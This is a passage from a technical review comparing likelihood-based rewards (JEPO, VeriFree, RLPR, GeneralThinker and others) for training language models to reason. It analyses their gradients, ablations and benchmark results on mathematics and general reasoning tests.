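For the four traces in the table, this gives advantages of 0.63, 0.12, −0.22 and −0.29. The signs and order are the same as with the plain probability. The trace that gets 75 still has a negative advantage, and the finished trace has a much higher advantage than the unfinished one. The damage from a useless trace is limited, because with four traces the advantage can't fall below log(3/4), or −0.29.

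The multi-sample bound still gives a rare success a large advantage. If three traces give the answer a probability of 0.000001 and the fourth gives it 0.001, the fourth gets an advantage of 5.5, compared with about 0.001 when the reward is the plain probability. The bound thus keeps the logarithm's sensitivity on hard questions, but one terrible trace no longer determines the signs of the other traces' advantages. However, the gradient estimate gets noisier as n grows.

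In practice, JEPO needs several additions. Tang and colleagues subtract 10 from the reward when a response lacks the phrase "the final answer is", and they found that smaller penalties made training less stable. They divide the advantages by their standard deviation and clip them between −1 and 1, since log-probabilities vary over a much wider range than rewards of 0 and 1. They also add a small penalty for moving away from the starting model and a coefficient to weight the answer term. They sum the log-probability over the answer's tokens without dividing by the answer's length.

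Their first test used MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 7,500 problems, sampling four responses to each. The comparison runs used the same settings and rewarded answers that a symbolic algebra program judged equal to the reference. Using the same program to score the tests favoured the comparison runs.

Most of the published results plot accuracy against the KL divergence from the starting model, which shows how much a policy gained for a given amount of change. On the training problems, the 8B model did best with checked answers, next best with the multi-sample bound and worst with the single-sample bound. On 2,500 test problems, the multi-sample bound and checked answers gave similar accuracy. Tang and colleagues suspect that training with checked answers overfitted more to the training problems. With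 JEPO, the 70B model reached about 70% on the test, modestly above the run with checked answers, after moving further from the starting model. Training accuracy at the same KL divergence improved as n increased from 1 to 8, as the theory predicts.

Zhou and colleagues cite Tang and Wang's work as showing that methods of this kind consistently do worse than checked rewards. The results for the single-sample bound on the training problems fit that claim, but the multi-sample results on the test problems don't, because JEPO matched checked rewards there even though the setting favoured checked rewards.

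A second test was closer to the purpose of the method, because the algebra program couldn't check at least 40% of the reference answers. One, for example, was a whole inequality with its quantifier. The 70B model trained on about 22,000 mathematics problems from Numina, a public collection. When the algebra program alone graded the results, JEPO improved a little more slowly than training with checked rewards. When a language model regraded the answers the program had rejected, JEPO came out slightly ahead, especially on the uncheckable problems. Tang and colleagues also tried using checked rewards whenever at least one sampled answer passed, and JEPO otherwise. This combination did about as well as checked rewards on the first measure and about as well as JEPO on the second.

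### Saying "6" after reasoning that ends in 7

Zhou and colleagues object to giving the answer term a weight of 1. Suppose the reference answer is 6 and the policy writes a trace that ends with a total of 7. The answer term still trains the policy to say "6" next. They argue that many such updates could teach the policy to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. VeriFree's weighting keeps these updates small.

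They offer this as a hypothesis, and none of the ablations in their main text changes the weight. The arithmetic in the train example supports it, since an unweighted answer term pushes hardest after the worst traces. Phan and colleagues also found that a model can learn to ignore its own reasoning. They trained a helper model that could see the correct answer to write traces leading to it. The helper imitated ordinary reasoning almost to the end and then gave the correct answer, whatever the reasoning had concluded. The KL divergence between its text and the main model's was only 0.61 up to the final-answer section, but 42.5 within it.

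However, a policy trained with LaTRO or JEPO doesn't see the answer. To say "6" after a trace that ends in 7, it has to remember the answer to that question or guess it from the wording, so the likely harm is that it memorizes the training answers. Tang and colleagues found that weights between 0 and 0.01 for the answer term generally worked best on MATH, and they suspect that a larger weight makes the policy memorize the reference answer regardless of the trace. A weight of about 1 worked better on the Numina problems and on proofs.

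Even with the weight of 1, LaTRO raised accuracy on GSM8K by 12.5 points on average, measured on unseen test questions for which its models wrote their own traces and answers. If training had badly damaged the link between the trace and the answer, accuracy should have fallen. Chen and colleagues didn't try a smaller weight, though, so LaTRO might have done better with one.

The objection also applies less to the multi-sample bound, because its answer term doesn't treat all traces alike. The gradient of the logarithm of an average is

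∇ log( (1/n) · Σ_i π(y* | x, z_i) ) = Σ_i w_i · ∇ log π(y* | x, z_i), with w_i = π(y* | x, z_i) / Σ_j π(y* | x, z_j)

Each trace's weight is its share of the group's total probability. For the four traces in the table, the weights are 0.60, 0.33, 0.07 and almost 0, so the policy learns to output "60" mainly after the good traces. But the weights always add up to 1. If all four traces end in 7, the policy still gets a full-strength push towards "6", where VeriFree would give it almost none. So the problem remains on questions where every trace fails, the ones the logarithm was meant to help with.

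On short mathematical answers, the evidence supports Zhou and colleagues' advice to keep the answer term small after bad traces. It doesn't show that policies learned to contradict their own reasoning, because none of these experiments measured how often an answer contradicted the trace before it.

### A log-probability reward without the answer term

Another solution is to drop the answer term, as Piao and Park (2026), at Yonsei University, do in *GeneralThinker*. They use the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward but treat it as a fixed number. No gradient passes through it, so the update doesn't train the policy directly on the reference answer. GRPO uses these rewards as it would use a verifier's.

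GeneralThinker also adjusts the advantage of each token in the trace. The program scores the finished trace again with the reference answer in the prompt, then compares each token's log-probability with the one the starting model gives without the answer. Tokens that the answer makes relatively more likely get a slightly higher advantage, and the others get a slightly lower one. The program clips extreme values, and the adjustment never reverses the sign of the trace's advantage. At the chosen strength of 0.1, each token's advantage stays within 10% of the trace's advantage.

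Piao and Park trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 21,000 questions from MATH and a general reasoning dataset. Two comparison runs used the same data, one with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and the other with the log-probability reward alone. They tested the models on seven mathematics and science benchmarks and four general ones, including MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the ablations in the lower rows.

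| Training | Mathematics and science | General |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.76 | 31.21 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 31.48 | 34.56 |
| Log-probability reward alone | 31.49 | 36.37 |
| With token adjustment, no controls | 31.93 | 34.31 |
| With token adjustment and clipping | 32.98 | 34.53 |
| With token adjustment and fixed sign | 32.28 | 35.07 |
| Full GeneralThinker | 33.97 | 37.04 |

Training with the plain log-probability reward matched training with checked answers in mathematics and science, and scored higher on all four general benchmarks. This is further evidence that training on short answers can work without an answer term. Piao and Park didn't include the plain probability reward, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues compare with the log-probability.

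The case for the token adjustment is weaker. More than half of the full method's 2.5-point lead over the plain log-probability reward in mathematics and science comes from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 questions, where the full method got four more right. On the general benchmarks, every partial version scored below the plain reward.

The results for different adjustment strengths are even harder to explain. A strength of 0 is the plain log-probability reward, which averaged 36.37 on the general benchmarks. The average fell to 34.51 at 0.05, rose to 37.04 at 0.1, and fell again to 34.96 at 0.2. A real effect of such a small adjustment would probably change more smoothly. Piao and Park conclude that moderate adjustment works best, but random differences of about two points between training runs would produce the same pattern. The log-probability reward's lead over checked answers on these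 benchmarks is also about two points. Piao and Park trained 3B and 7B models too, but at those sizes they report only the full method and the untrained model, so the comparison with checked answers comes only from the 1.5B model.

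## Averaging over answer tokens and subtracting the score without reasoning

In VeriFree and the log-probability methods, one unlikely token can make the reward for a whole answer very low, because a single factor near zero makes the product of the token probabilities nearly zero and its logarithm a large negative number. The token may be unlikely for a harmless reason, for instance because the policy would have used a synonym. RLPR, which Yu and colleagues published in June 2025, averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. It also subtracts the score the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so that a trace is rewarded only for how much it raises that score.

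### The mean token probability

In RLPR, the policy writes a complete response, and the program replaces its answer with the reference answer, as in VeriFree. The reward is the average probability of the reference answer's n tokens:

r(z) = (1/n) · Σ_t π(y*_t | x, z, y*_<t)

Here y*_t is the answer's token number t, and y*_<t stands for the answer tokens before it.

Yu and colleagues give an example with a three-token answer. The tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one trace, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. If the reward is the product of the probabilities, it rises fivefold, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, because of a small change in one token's probability. The means are almost the same, at 0.537 and 0.55.

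The fivefold ratio matters less than it seems, because the advantages depend on differences between rewards, and the two products differ by only 0.025. If these were the only two traces in a group, GRPO would give them advantages of −1 and 1 with either reward, since it divides by the standard deviation. The choice of reward has more effect in a larger group, so the table adds two invented traces to the example and shows the GRPO advantages.

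| Trace | Token probabilities | Product | Advantage | Mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, worded like the reference | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | 1.73 | 0.90 | 1.38 |
| Right, but favours a synonym for the first word | 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.032 | −0.52 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Right, but strongly favours the synonym | 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.006 | −0.60 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Wrong | 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.002 | −0.61 | 0.15 | −1.45 |

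With the product, the update lowers the probability of the two traces that favour a synonym almost as much as that of the wrong trace, whereas with the mean it barely changes those two and mostly lowers the probability of the wrong one.

The mean also doesn't shrink as the answer gets longer, so RLPR could train on questions that VeriFree's length limit would have excluded.

However, the reward is no longer equivalent to exact-match checking, as VeriFree's is, because the mean token probability is not the probability of any answer the policy could give. It is the share of the reference answer's tokens that the policy would get right on average if it were given the correct earlier tokens each time. A policy can increase this reward without becoming more likely to write the whole answer correctly.

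Supplying the earlier reference tokens can give a wrong trace a high mean probability. Suppose the reference answer is "The current flows from B to A", with one token per word, and a trace concludes that the current flows from A to B. The first four words might each have a probability of 0.95, "B" only 0.05, and "to" 0.99. The final "A" also gets 0.99, because A is the only other terminal. The mean is 0.83. After a correct trace, with 0.95 for "B", it would be 0.96. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.04 for the wrong trace and 0.76 for the correct one.

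The wrong trace still has the lower mean, so it would get a negative advantage if nothing else varied. Yu and colleagues show a similar case, where a response put two options in the wrong order and the probability dropped at the token where the reference answer departed from that order. But the two traces' means differ by only 0.13, and in a longer sentence the difference would be smaller, so ordinary variation in the probabilities of the other words could hide it.

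### Subtracting the no-reasoning score

Some reference answers are likely whatever the policy writes before them. The policy may know the answer already, or the question may allow only two replies. Yu and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of a contribution from the trace and a contribution from everything else, such as the question and the wording of the answer. To estimate the second part, they compute a no-reasoning score, r′, which is the mean token probability of the reference answer when it follows the question directly. The final reward is

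r̂(z) = clip( r(z) − r′, 0, 1 )

where the clipping replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. If the answer has a mean token probability of 0.8 after the trace and 0.5 without it, the trace gets 0.3. The upper limit never has any effect, because neither score can lie outside the range from 0 to 1.

The subtraction sounds sensible, but it does very little in training that compares traces for the same question. The no-reasoning score doesn't depend on the trace, so it is the same number for every trace in the group. With G traces and a leave-one-out baseline, and leaving the clipping aside, the advantage is

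(r_i − r′) − (1/(G−1)) · Σ_{j≠i} (r_j − r′) = r_i − (1/(G−1)) · Σ_{j≠i} r_j

and r′ has disappeared. It disappears in the same way when GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the standard deviation either, so GRPO's division makes no difference. Only the clipping can affect the update.

Suppose four traces have mean token probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the score without reasoning is 0.5. The advantages are again computed as in GRPO.

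| Mean token probability | Advantage | After subtracting 0.5 | After clipping | Advantage after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.45 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| 0.4 | −0.48 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.76 |
| 0.2 | −1.26 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.76 |

Clipping removes the difference between the two traces that did worse than no reasoning. It also raises the group average, so the second trace gets a negative advantage even though it made the answer more likely. If all four traces had scored below 0.5, every reward would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

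Clipping thus reduces the influence of questions that the policy can already answer without reasoning. It can also make the rewards for such a question vary so little that RLPR discards it. This may be useful because it concentrates training on questions where a trace helps, but it also removes information about which traces do the most harm.

The subtraction itself would matter in an algorithm that compares rewards across questions. Yu and colleagues make the same point about dividing by the length of the answer, which they note is redundant in GRPO but could be crucial in REINFORCE++, an algorithm without normalization inside each group. They don't extend the point to subtracting the no-reasoning score.

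Yu and colleagues used GRPO by default, with eight responses per question, so the cancellation applies to their own ablation. On TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science and mathematics problems, the full method scored 55.4 and the plain mean token probability reward scored 52.7. On Minerva Math, the scores were 56.5 and 54.1. They conclude that removing the bias from the reward works, but under GRPO any real improvement has to come from the clipping. A run with subtraction but no clipping would test this, and it should score the same as the plain reward apart from random variation.

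The improvement may also be partly due to chance. TheoremQA has 747 questions once those with images are removed, so the standard error of a score is up to 1.8 points, and the ablation doesn't include repeated training runs. Both tests moved in the same direction, which is some evidence for a real effect. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' version of this reward uses a leave-one-out baseline and omits the subtraction.

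### An update that trains only the trace

RLPR applies the policy gradient to the whole response, including the answer y that the policy generated:

E[ r̂(z) · ∇ log π(z, y | x) ] = E[ r̂(z) · ∇ log π(z | x) ] + E[ r̂(z) · ∇ log π(y | x, z) ]

The program replaced the generated answer before computing the reward, so the reward depends on the trace alone. For a given trace, r̂(z) is therefore the same whatever answer followed, and the last term contains the average

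Σ_y π(y | x, z) · ∇ log π(y | x, z) = Σ_y ∇π(y | x, z) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. The second term vanishes on average, and only the trace term is left.

For example, suppose that after a trace the policy answers "60" nine times in ten and "75" once in ten, with each number a single token. Both answers get the same reward. A sampled "60" raises the logit of "60" in proportion to 0.1, and a sampled "75" lowers it in proportion to 0.9, so on average the nine increases cancel the one decrease. In a real run, the sampled answers only add some noise to the update. The cancellation is also only approximate, because Yu and colleagues make four updates on each batch of responses and limit how far each update can go.

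This conflicts with one of their arguments for the reward. They write that if the reference answer is 200, then 199 is generally a better answer than 1, and that a right-or-wrong check can't express this. But RLPR's reward can't compare the two answers either. Two responses with the same trace get the same reward even if one ends in 199 and the other in 1. The reward can favour a nearly correct response only if its trace makes "200" more likely.

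VeriFree also does not use the generated answer, but its update includes the answer term. Yu and colleagues describe this term as an auxiliary fine-tuning loss, although Zhou and colleagues derived it as part of the gradient of the average reward.

The full gradient of RLPR's average reward has an answer term too. Ignoring the subtraction and the clipping, and writing p_t for the probability of answer token t, it is

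E[ (1/n) · Σ_t p_t · ∇ log p_t ]

RLPR leaves this out and treats the reward as a fixed number, as GeneralThinker does with the log-probability. RLPR's update makes traces with high rewards more common, but it doesn't follow the full gradient of the average reward.

RLPR has no answer term, so it never trains the policy to write "60" after working that leads to 75, and the objection about contradictory answers doesn't apply. But it also doesn't directly train the policy to word answers like the reference. If the policy tends to write 1.6 where the reference is 8/5, VeriFree can raise the probability of "8/5" after a good trace, while RLPR can only favour traces that already make "8/5" likely, such as ones that work in fractions.

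RLPR also gives the whole trace a single reward. In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues object that this assigns no credit to individual steps, so their method also scores partial traces. In their own runs, it averaged 70.7% on the reading-comprehension test DROP, compared with 67.6% for RLPR and 63.3% for VeriFree.

### Results on three model families

Yu and colleagues trained mainly on WebInstruct, the web collection also used for VeriFree, but removed questions on mathematics and history and those at elementary or middle-school level. They then had GPT-4.1-mini rate how much reasoning each remaining question required. This left about 78,000 questions. Their main model was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, with no prior supervised fine-tuning. Each training step used 768 questions.

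For the most direct comparison, Yu's team trained the same model on the same data with a rule-based verifier. The only other difference was that this run discarded questions by accuracy instead of by the spread of the rewards. They also tested General Reasoner, a 7B model that another group had trained with rewards from the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that Zhou's team used for comparison. Zhou's team had published VeriFree results only for Qwen3, so Yu's team ran the official code on Qwen2.5-7B. They tried two prompt templates and kept the better one.

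All scores are percentages, averaged over between two and 16 attempts per question.

| Benchmark | Base model | Rule-based verifier | General Reasoner | VeriFree | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 45.3 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 53.8 | 56.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32.4 | 36.2 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 37.6 |
| TheoremQA | 41.4 | 52.2 | 52.1 | 47.6 | 55.4 |
| WebInstruct, held-out questions | 60.4 | 75.3 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 75.5 |
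| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 78.0 |
| Minerva Math | 37.6 | 54.9 | 51.7 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.5 | 17.7 | 16.0 | 12.5 | 16.3 |
| Average | 40.9 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 49.4 | 53.6 |

RLPR improved the base model by almost 13 points on average, including on mathematics, which its training questions were chosen to exclude. It beat the rule-based verifier on six of the seven tests, but its average lead was only one point, and more than 40% of that came from TheoremQA. That lead is small, given that rules should be weakest on this material, as a human-labelled test by the same team confirms. The rule-based run also scored slightly higher than General Reasoner, which used a trained verifier. But General Reasoner was trained with a different recipe, so the comparison is weak evidence about the verifier alone.

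The training data also contributed to the results. A run with a rule-based reward, trained only on mathematics questions, scored 50.3 on TheoremQA and 50.6 on Minerva. Switching to the general questions with the same kind of reward raised these scores to 52.2 and 54.9. Switching to RLPR's reward then raised them to 55.4 and 56.5. On Minerva, the change of questions helped more than the change of reward.

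The other two model families started from instruction-tuned versions. RLPR raised the average of Llama3.1-8B by 6.4 points, to 42.3, while the rule-based run reached 38.5. For Gemma2-2B, RLPR reached 26.0 and the rule-based run 25.3. The Llama result is RLPR's largest lead over rules, but the two runs differed in more than the reward. Filtering by accuracy would have removed over 90% of the questions for Llama and Gemma, so Yu and colleagues turned this filter off in the rule-based runs. To keep training stable, they also made one update per batch in those runs, compared with four in the RLPR runs.

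A separate experiment on mathematics questions added RLPR's advantages to those from a rule-based verifier. The combination scored higher than the verifier alone on TheoremQA (48.8 versus 44.8) but lower on Minerva (49.0 versus 50.0). The evidence is therefore mixed on whether the extra reward helps where rules already work well.

VeriFree did worse in these tests than in its developers' own, where it matched or slightly beat a model-based verifier. The difference doesn't show that either team made a mistake, because these tests used an older base model, different baselines and different grading. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge for the harder tests, including TheoremQA and Minerva, because rule-based scoring made errors, and their released code lets users grade with either rules or a judge model. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the method of extracting answers can by itself shift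 MATH scores by up to 10 points. Scores from the two papers therefore aren't directly comparable. The rerun also compares two whole training recipes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging or the missing answer term.

### Replacing the mean with the product

The ablation of the averaging comes closer to isolating its effect. When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean with the likelihood of the whole answer and kept the rest of RLPR, the score fell from 55.4 to 33.5 on TheoremQA and from 56.5 to 34.2 on Minerva. Training with this reward made the model worse than the untrained base model, which scored 41.4 and 37.6.

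The product can't be the whole explanation, because VeriFree also uses it and improved the same base model to 47.6 and 49.0. But VeriFree trains only on short answers. RLPR's data had no such limit, and when the answer is long, the product is tiny after every trace. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can then magnify meaningless differences. If three traces give the answer a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a fourth gives it 10⁻⁸, the fourth gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if the fourth were correct and the others wrong. VeriFree doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its largest advantage here would be about 10⁻⁸.

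This explanation is plausible but untested, and which reward the ablation used is not entirely clear. Yu and colleagues' formula for the likelihood takes the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. That would make it a geometric mean, which doesn't shrink with length, but their description and numerical examples fit the plain product. In the three-token example, the geometric means are 0.18 and 0.32, so a geometric mean would still be more sensitive to one unlikely token than the ordinary mean. Whichever reward was used, the experiment is strong evidence that averaging matters within RLPR, but it doesn't show that multiplying fails in general.

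### Changing the prompt template

A reward computed by the policy could depend on how the prompt asks for the answer. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLPR and with VeriFree, using three prompt templates: VeriFree's own, one from DeepSeek-R1, and one that moved the formatting instructions into the user's message. All runs used VeriFree's dataset, which has short answers, and made one update per batch of 128 questions.

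RLPR reached similar average scores with all three templates, and its responses settled at similar lengths. VeriFree's results varied more, with a drop of 8 points at step 400 under one template. Averaging may help even when answers are short. If a template makes the first answer token unlikely, the product of the token probabilities shrinks for every trace, whereas their mean falls by at most that token's share.

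However, the 8-point drop occurred with VeriFree's own template, which had worked better for VeriFree than RLPR's template in the 7B experiments. A fixed weakness in the template would not easily explain both results, but instability in a single training run might. The test suggests that RLPR trains more steadily than VeriFree on this small model, but without repeated runs, it's unclear how much of the drop was due to the template.

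## How the rewards compare on questions with short, checkable answers

The VeriFree, JEPO and RLPR experiments used different training data, starting models and update rules, so we can't tell from their published scores which reward works best. Kwiatkowski and colleagues removed most of these differences by training the same two models on the same questions with each reward. The rewards performed almost equally well when the trained models always gave their most likely answer, but very differently when the models sampled their answers.

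### The same training with different rewards

The study used the 3-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The two training sets were MATH, with about 7,000 problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000. Both consist of mathematics problems with short answers. In the main runs, each update used eight questions with 32 traces each, and every reward used the leave-one-out baseline. JEPO, which computes its advantages from the whole group, ran with only four traces per question because it is hard to implement efficiently for large groups. The published scores are averages over two random seeds.

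In the runs with checked answers, a program compared the policy's answer with the reference string. An exact match earned 100 points, a wrong answer in the right format 10, and a response without a readable answer 0. The tests also required an exact match. Requiring an exact match makes the checked reward equivalent on average to the probability reward, apart from the points for format. A program that also accepted equivalent answers, such as 1.6 for 8/5, would have been a better checker because it would have given the policy more correct answers to learn from.

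The table shows Llama's results on MATH, with accuracy in percent. Greedy decoding always takes the model's most likely token, and sampling at temperature 1 draws each token from the model's unmodified distribution. The perplexity is that of the reference answer after a single trace.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 |
| SFT on the answers, no trace | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
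| Checked answers | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |

With greedy decoding, the four rewards are within 1.5 points of each other. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that all the likelihood rewards beat checked answers when each question has 32 traces. But in their results for Qwen on DeepScaleR, the log-probability reward scored 37.9 and checked answers scored 38.3. That checked score has a spread of ±2.4 between seeds, so the result is a tie, but several of the likelihood rewards' wins are no clearer. The only substantial lead is for Llama on DeepScaleR, where checked answers scored 28.6 and the likelihood rewards scored between 30.8 and 32.4. In the other three combinations of model and dataset, no likelihood reward led by more than 1.6 points.

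Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer. This changed greedy accuracy by less than a point in every combination.

Some of the improvement over the untrained models probably has little to do with reasoning. The tests counted an answer as wrong unless it matched the reference string exactly, so a model could gain a lot by learning the expected notation. SFT also teaches notation, but it made Llama slightly less accurate because the model had to answer without writing out any steps.

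### Spreading probability over plausible answers

Models trained with the log-probability reward did much worse when they sampled their answers than when they used greedy decoding. Llama's accuracy on MATH was 8.6 points lower with sampling after training with this reward, but only 1.4 points lower after training with checked answers. Across the four combinations, sampled accuracy was 7 to 13 points lower with the log-probability reward than with checked answers, although the log-probability reward gave the lowest perplexity every time.

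The logarithm explains both results. Suppose that a certain kind of trace leaves two answers open. The reference answer is "60" for six in ten of these questions and "75" for the other four, and nothing in the question or the trace shows which. The policy gives "60" a probability of p and "75" a probability of 1 − p. The average log-probability reward is

0.6 · log p + 0.4 · log(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.6. Training with this reward therefore moves the policy towards probabilities that match how often each answer is correct. The average probability reward is

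0.6 · p + 0.4 · (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2 · p

which keeps rising until p = 1. Training with this reward pushes the policy to put everything on the likelier answer. An exact-match check has the same average and the same effect.

The next table compares a policy at p = 0.6 with one at p = 0.99. It treats each answer as a single token.

| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy | 60% | 60% |
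| Sampled accuracy | 52% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 1.96 | 6.35 |
| At least one correct answer in two samples | 76% | 61% |

Both policies give "60" under greedy decoding, so they score the same. When sampled, the first policy often gives the less likely answer, but it never assigns the reference answer a very low probability. The second assigns it only 0.01 on four questions out of ten, which greatly raises its perplexity. Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the same explanation, that raising the right answer's probability from 0 to 0.01 hardly changes the probability reward but makes a large difference to the log-probability.

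Perplexity is poor with the probability reward partly because the model may be confident in the right answer after one trace and in a wrong answer after the next. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged the answer's probability over 32 traces before taking the logarithm, Llama's perplexity on MATH fell from 7.1 to about 3.7. With the log-probability reward, it fell only from 2.2 to about 2.0, because the model already gave the reference answer some probability after single traces.

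The mean token probability falls between the two in both sampled accuracy and perplexity. Its low perplexity probably comes from the answer term. With the product of the token probabilities, an unlikely first token reduces the weight of the whole answer term to almost nothing, so the policy hardly learns the tokens after it. With the mean, each token's weight depends on its own probability, so the policy keeps learning the rest of the answer.

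### Which measure matters

Greedy accuracy is the relevant measure for a user who wants one answer to a question, and the choice of reward makes little difference to it. A policy trained on log-probabilities has spread-out probabilities, but this doesn't reduce its greedy accuracy, because greedy decoding uses only the most likely token at each step.

Sampled accuracy matters when the policy has to run at temperature 1. For instance, if a developer follows this training with reinforcement learning on checked answers, the policy will again sample its responses, and one trained on log-probabilities will start with fewer correct ones. But spreading probability across answers can help when a program can test several attempts and keep one that works. In the example, the policy at p = 0.6 finds the right answer within two samples 76% of the time, while the confident policy mostly repeats its first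 answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues didn't measure success over several attempts, so the size of this benefit in practice is unknown.

Perplexity matters when someone uses the model's probabilities directly, for example to pass uncertain cases to a person, but it is a poor guide to whether the model can solve problems. On MATH, Llama had a much lower perplexity after SFT without reasoning traces than after training with checked answers, but only about a third of the accuracy. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, training with checked answers raised greedy accuracy from 14.0% to 38.3%, while perplexity rose from 13.1 to 34.9.

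Perplexity is useful for comparing the log-probability reward with SFT, since both train the model to raise the answer's log-probability. The reward gave a lower perplexity than SFT in all four combinations, so the traces must contain information that helps predict the answer.

### Do log-probability rewards trail checked answers?

Zhou and colleagues' claim that log-probability methods consistently do worse than checked rewards is too strong. It is based on the JEPO experiment on MATH, since their main text has no log-probability run of its own. The claim fits that experiment's results on the training problems but not on the test problems, which better measure what a policy has learned. The first version of the JEPO paper, *Learning to chain-of-thought with Jensen's evidence lower bound* (Tang, Wang and Munos, 2025), had concluded from the same experiment that the bound was as effective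 as training with an external reward.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspect that decoding temperature made the plain log-probability reward look weak in that experiment. Tang and colleagues tested only at temperature 1, where Kwiatkowski's team also found the reward far behind. But temperature can't be the whole explanation, because the multi-sample bound matched checked answers at the same temperature in Tang's experiment. In Kwiatkowski's own runs with JEPO, sampled accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower than with checked answers, so the two studies disagree on this point.

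Group size, the number of traces per question, also matters. The table shows the greedy accuracy of each reward minus that of checked answers, in percentage points. Each column compares runs with the same group size.

| Model and dataset | Log-probability, 32 traces | Log-probability, 4 traces | JEPO, 4 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | +0.6 | −1.5 | +1.1 |
| Qwen, MATH | +1.0 | −1.5 | +0.8 |
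| Llama, DeepScaleR | +3.9 | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | −0.4 | −1.7 | −0.8 |

With four traces, the plain log-probability reward trailed in three of the four combinations, but with 32 it led in three. Going from four to 32 traces raised its greedy accuracy by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.5 for checked answers. A likely reason is the outlier problem JEPO was meant to fix. One trace with a tiny answer probability can distort the baseline in a group of four, but it has much less influence in a group of 32. Seeds differ by up to 2.7 points in the four-trace runs, so the individual differences are uncertain. Still, an experiment with four traces, like Tang's, puts the plain reward at a disadvantage.

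Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong difference between JEPO and the plain log-probability reward under greedy decoding, and they consider JEPO's extra complexity unjustified in their setting. In their sampled scores, however, JEPO beat the plain reward by 3.5 to 6.2 points in all four combinations when both used four traces. This fits JEPO's objective, which penalises a single confidently wrong trace only slightly as long as others in the group succeed.

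Training length may also have contributed, but this is harder to judge. For its 8B model, Tang's team used 128 questions per update, 16 times as many as Kwiatkowski's, and a learning rate 25 times lower. They also plotted accuracy on MATH against distance from the starting model, so the two studies' training lengths can't be compared directly. Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention longer training as a possible reason for JEPO's better results on proofs, but not for short answers. In one of Tang's ablations on MATH, accuracy on the training problems eventually fell slightly as training continued, which gives no reason to expect more training to help.

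The weight of the answer term may explain the remaining disagreement about JEPO better than any of these. On MATH, Tang and colleagues generally got their best results with almost no weight on this term, while the loss in Kwiatkowski's appendix gives it full weight. In the example with "60" and "75", the answer term pulls the policy directly towards p = 0.6. Without it, the policy can still move there less directly, by learning to write traces that leave both answers open. A small weight should therefore leave the answers more concentrated and sampled accuracy higher. Neither study tested this, and the two also differ in model size, how they graded answers and whether SFT came first.

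### Random rewards and the choice of model

Much of the evidence for likelihood rewards, including most of the VeriFree and RLPR experiments, comes from Qwen models. Some Qwen models have improved even when the reward had nothing to do with the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

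A random reward shouldn't teach anything on average. If a coin toss decides each reward, the advantage A is independent of the response and averages zero, so

E[ A · ∇ log π(z, y | x) ] = E[A] · E[ ∇ log π(z, y | x) ] = 0

Any lasting improvement has to come from something this formula leaves out. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations. The first is clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update, which may favour habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of program code. The second is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The third is that strong models in general benefit. Some researchers calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the improvement, and they also found gains outside the Qwen family.

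*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly made calculation problems that it couldn't have seen, and the results support the second explanation. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

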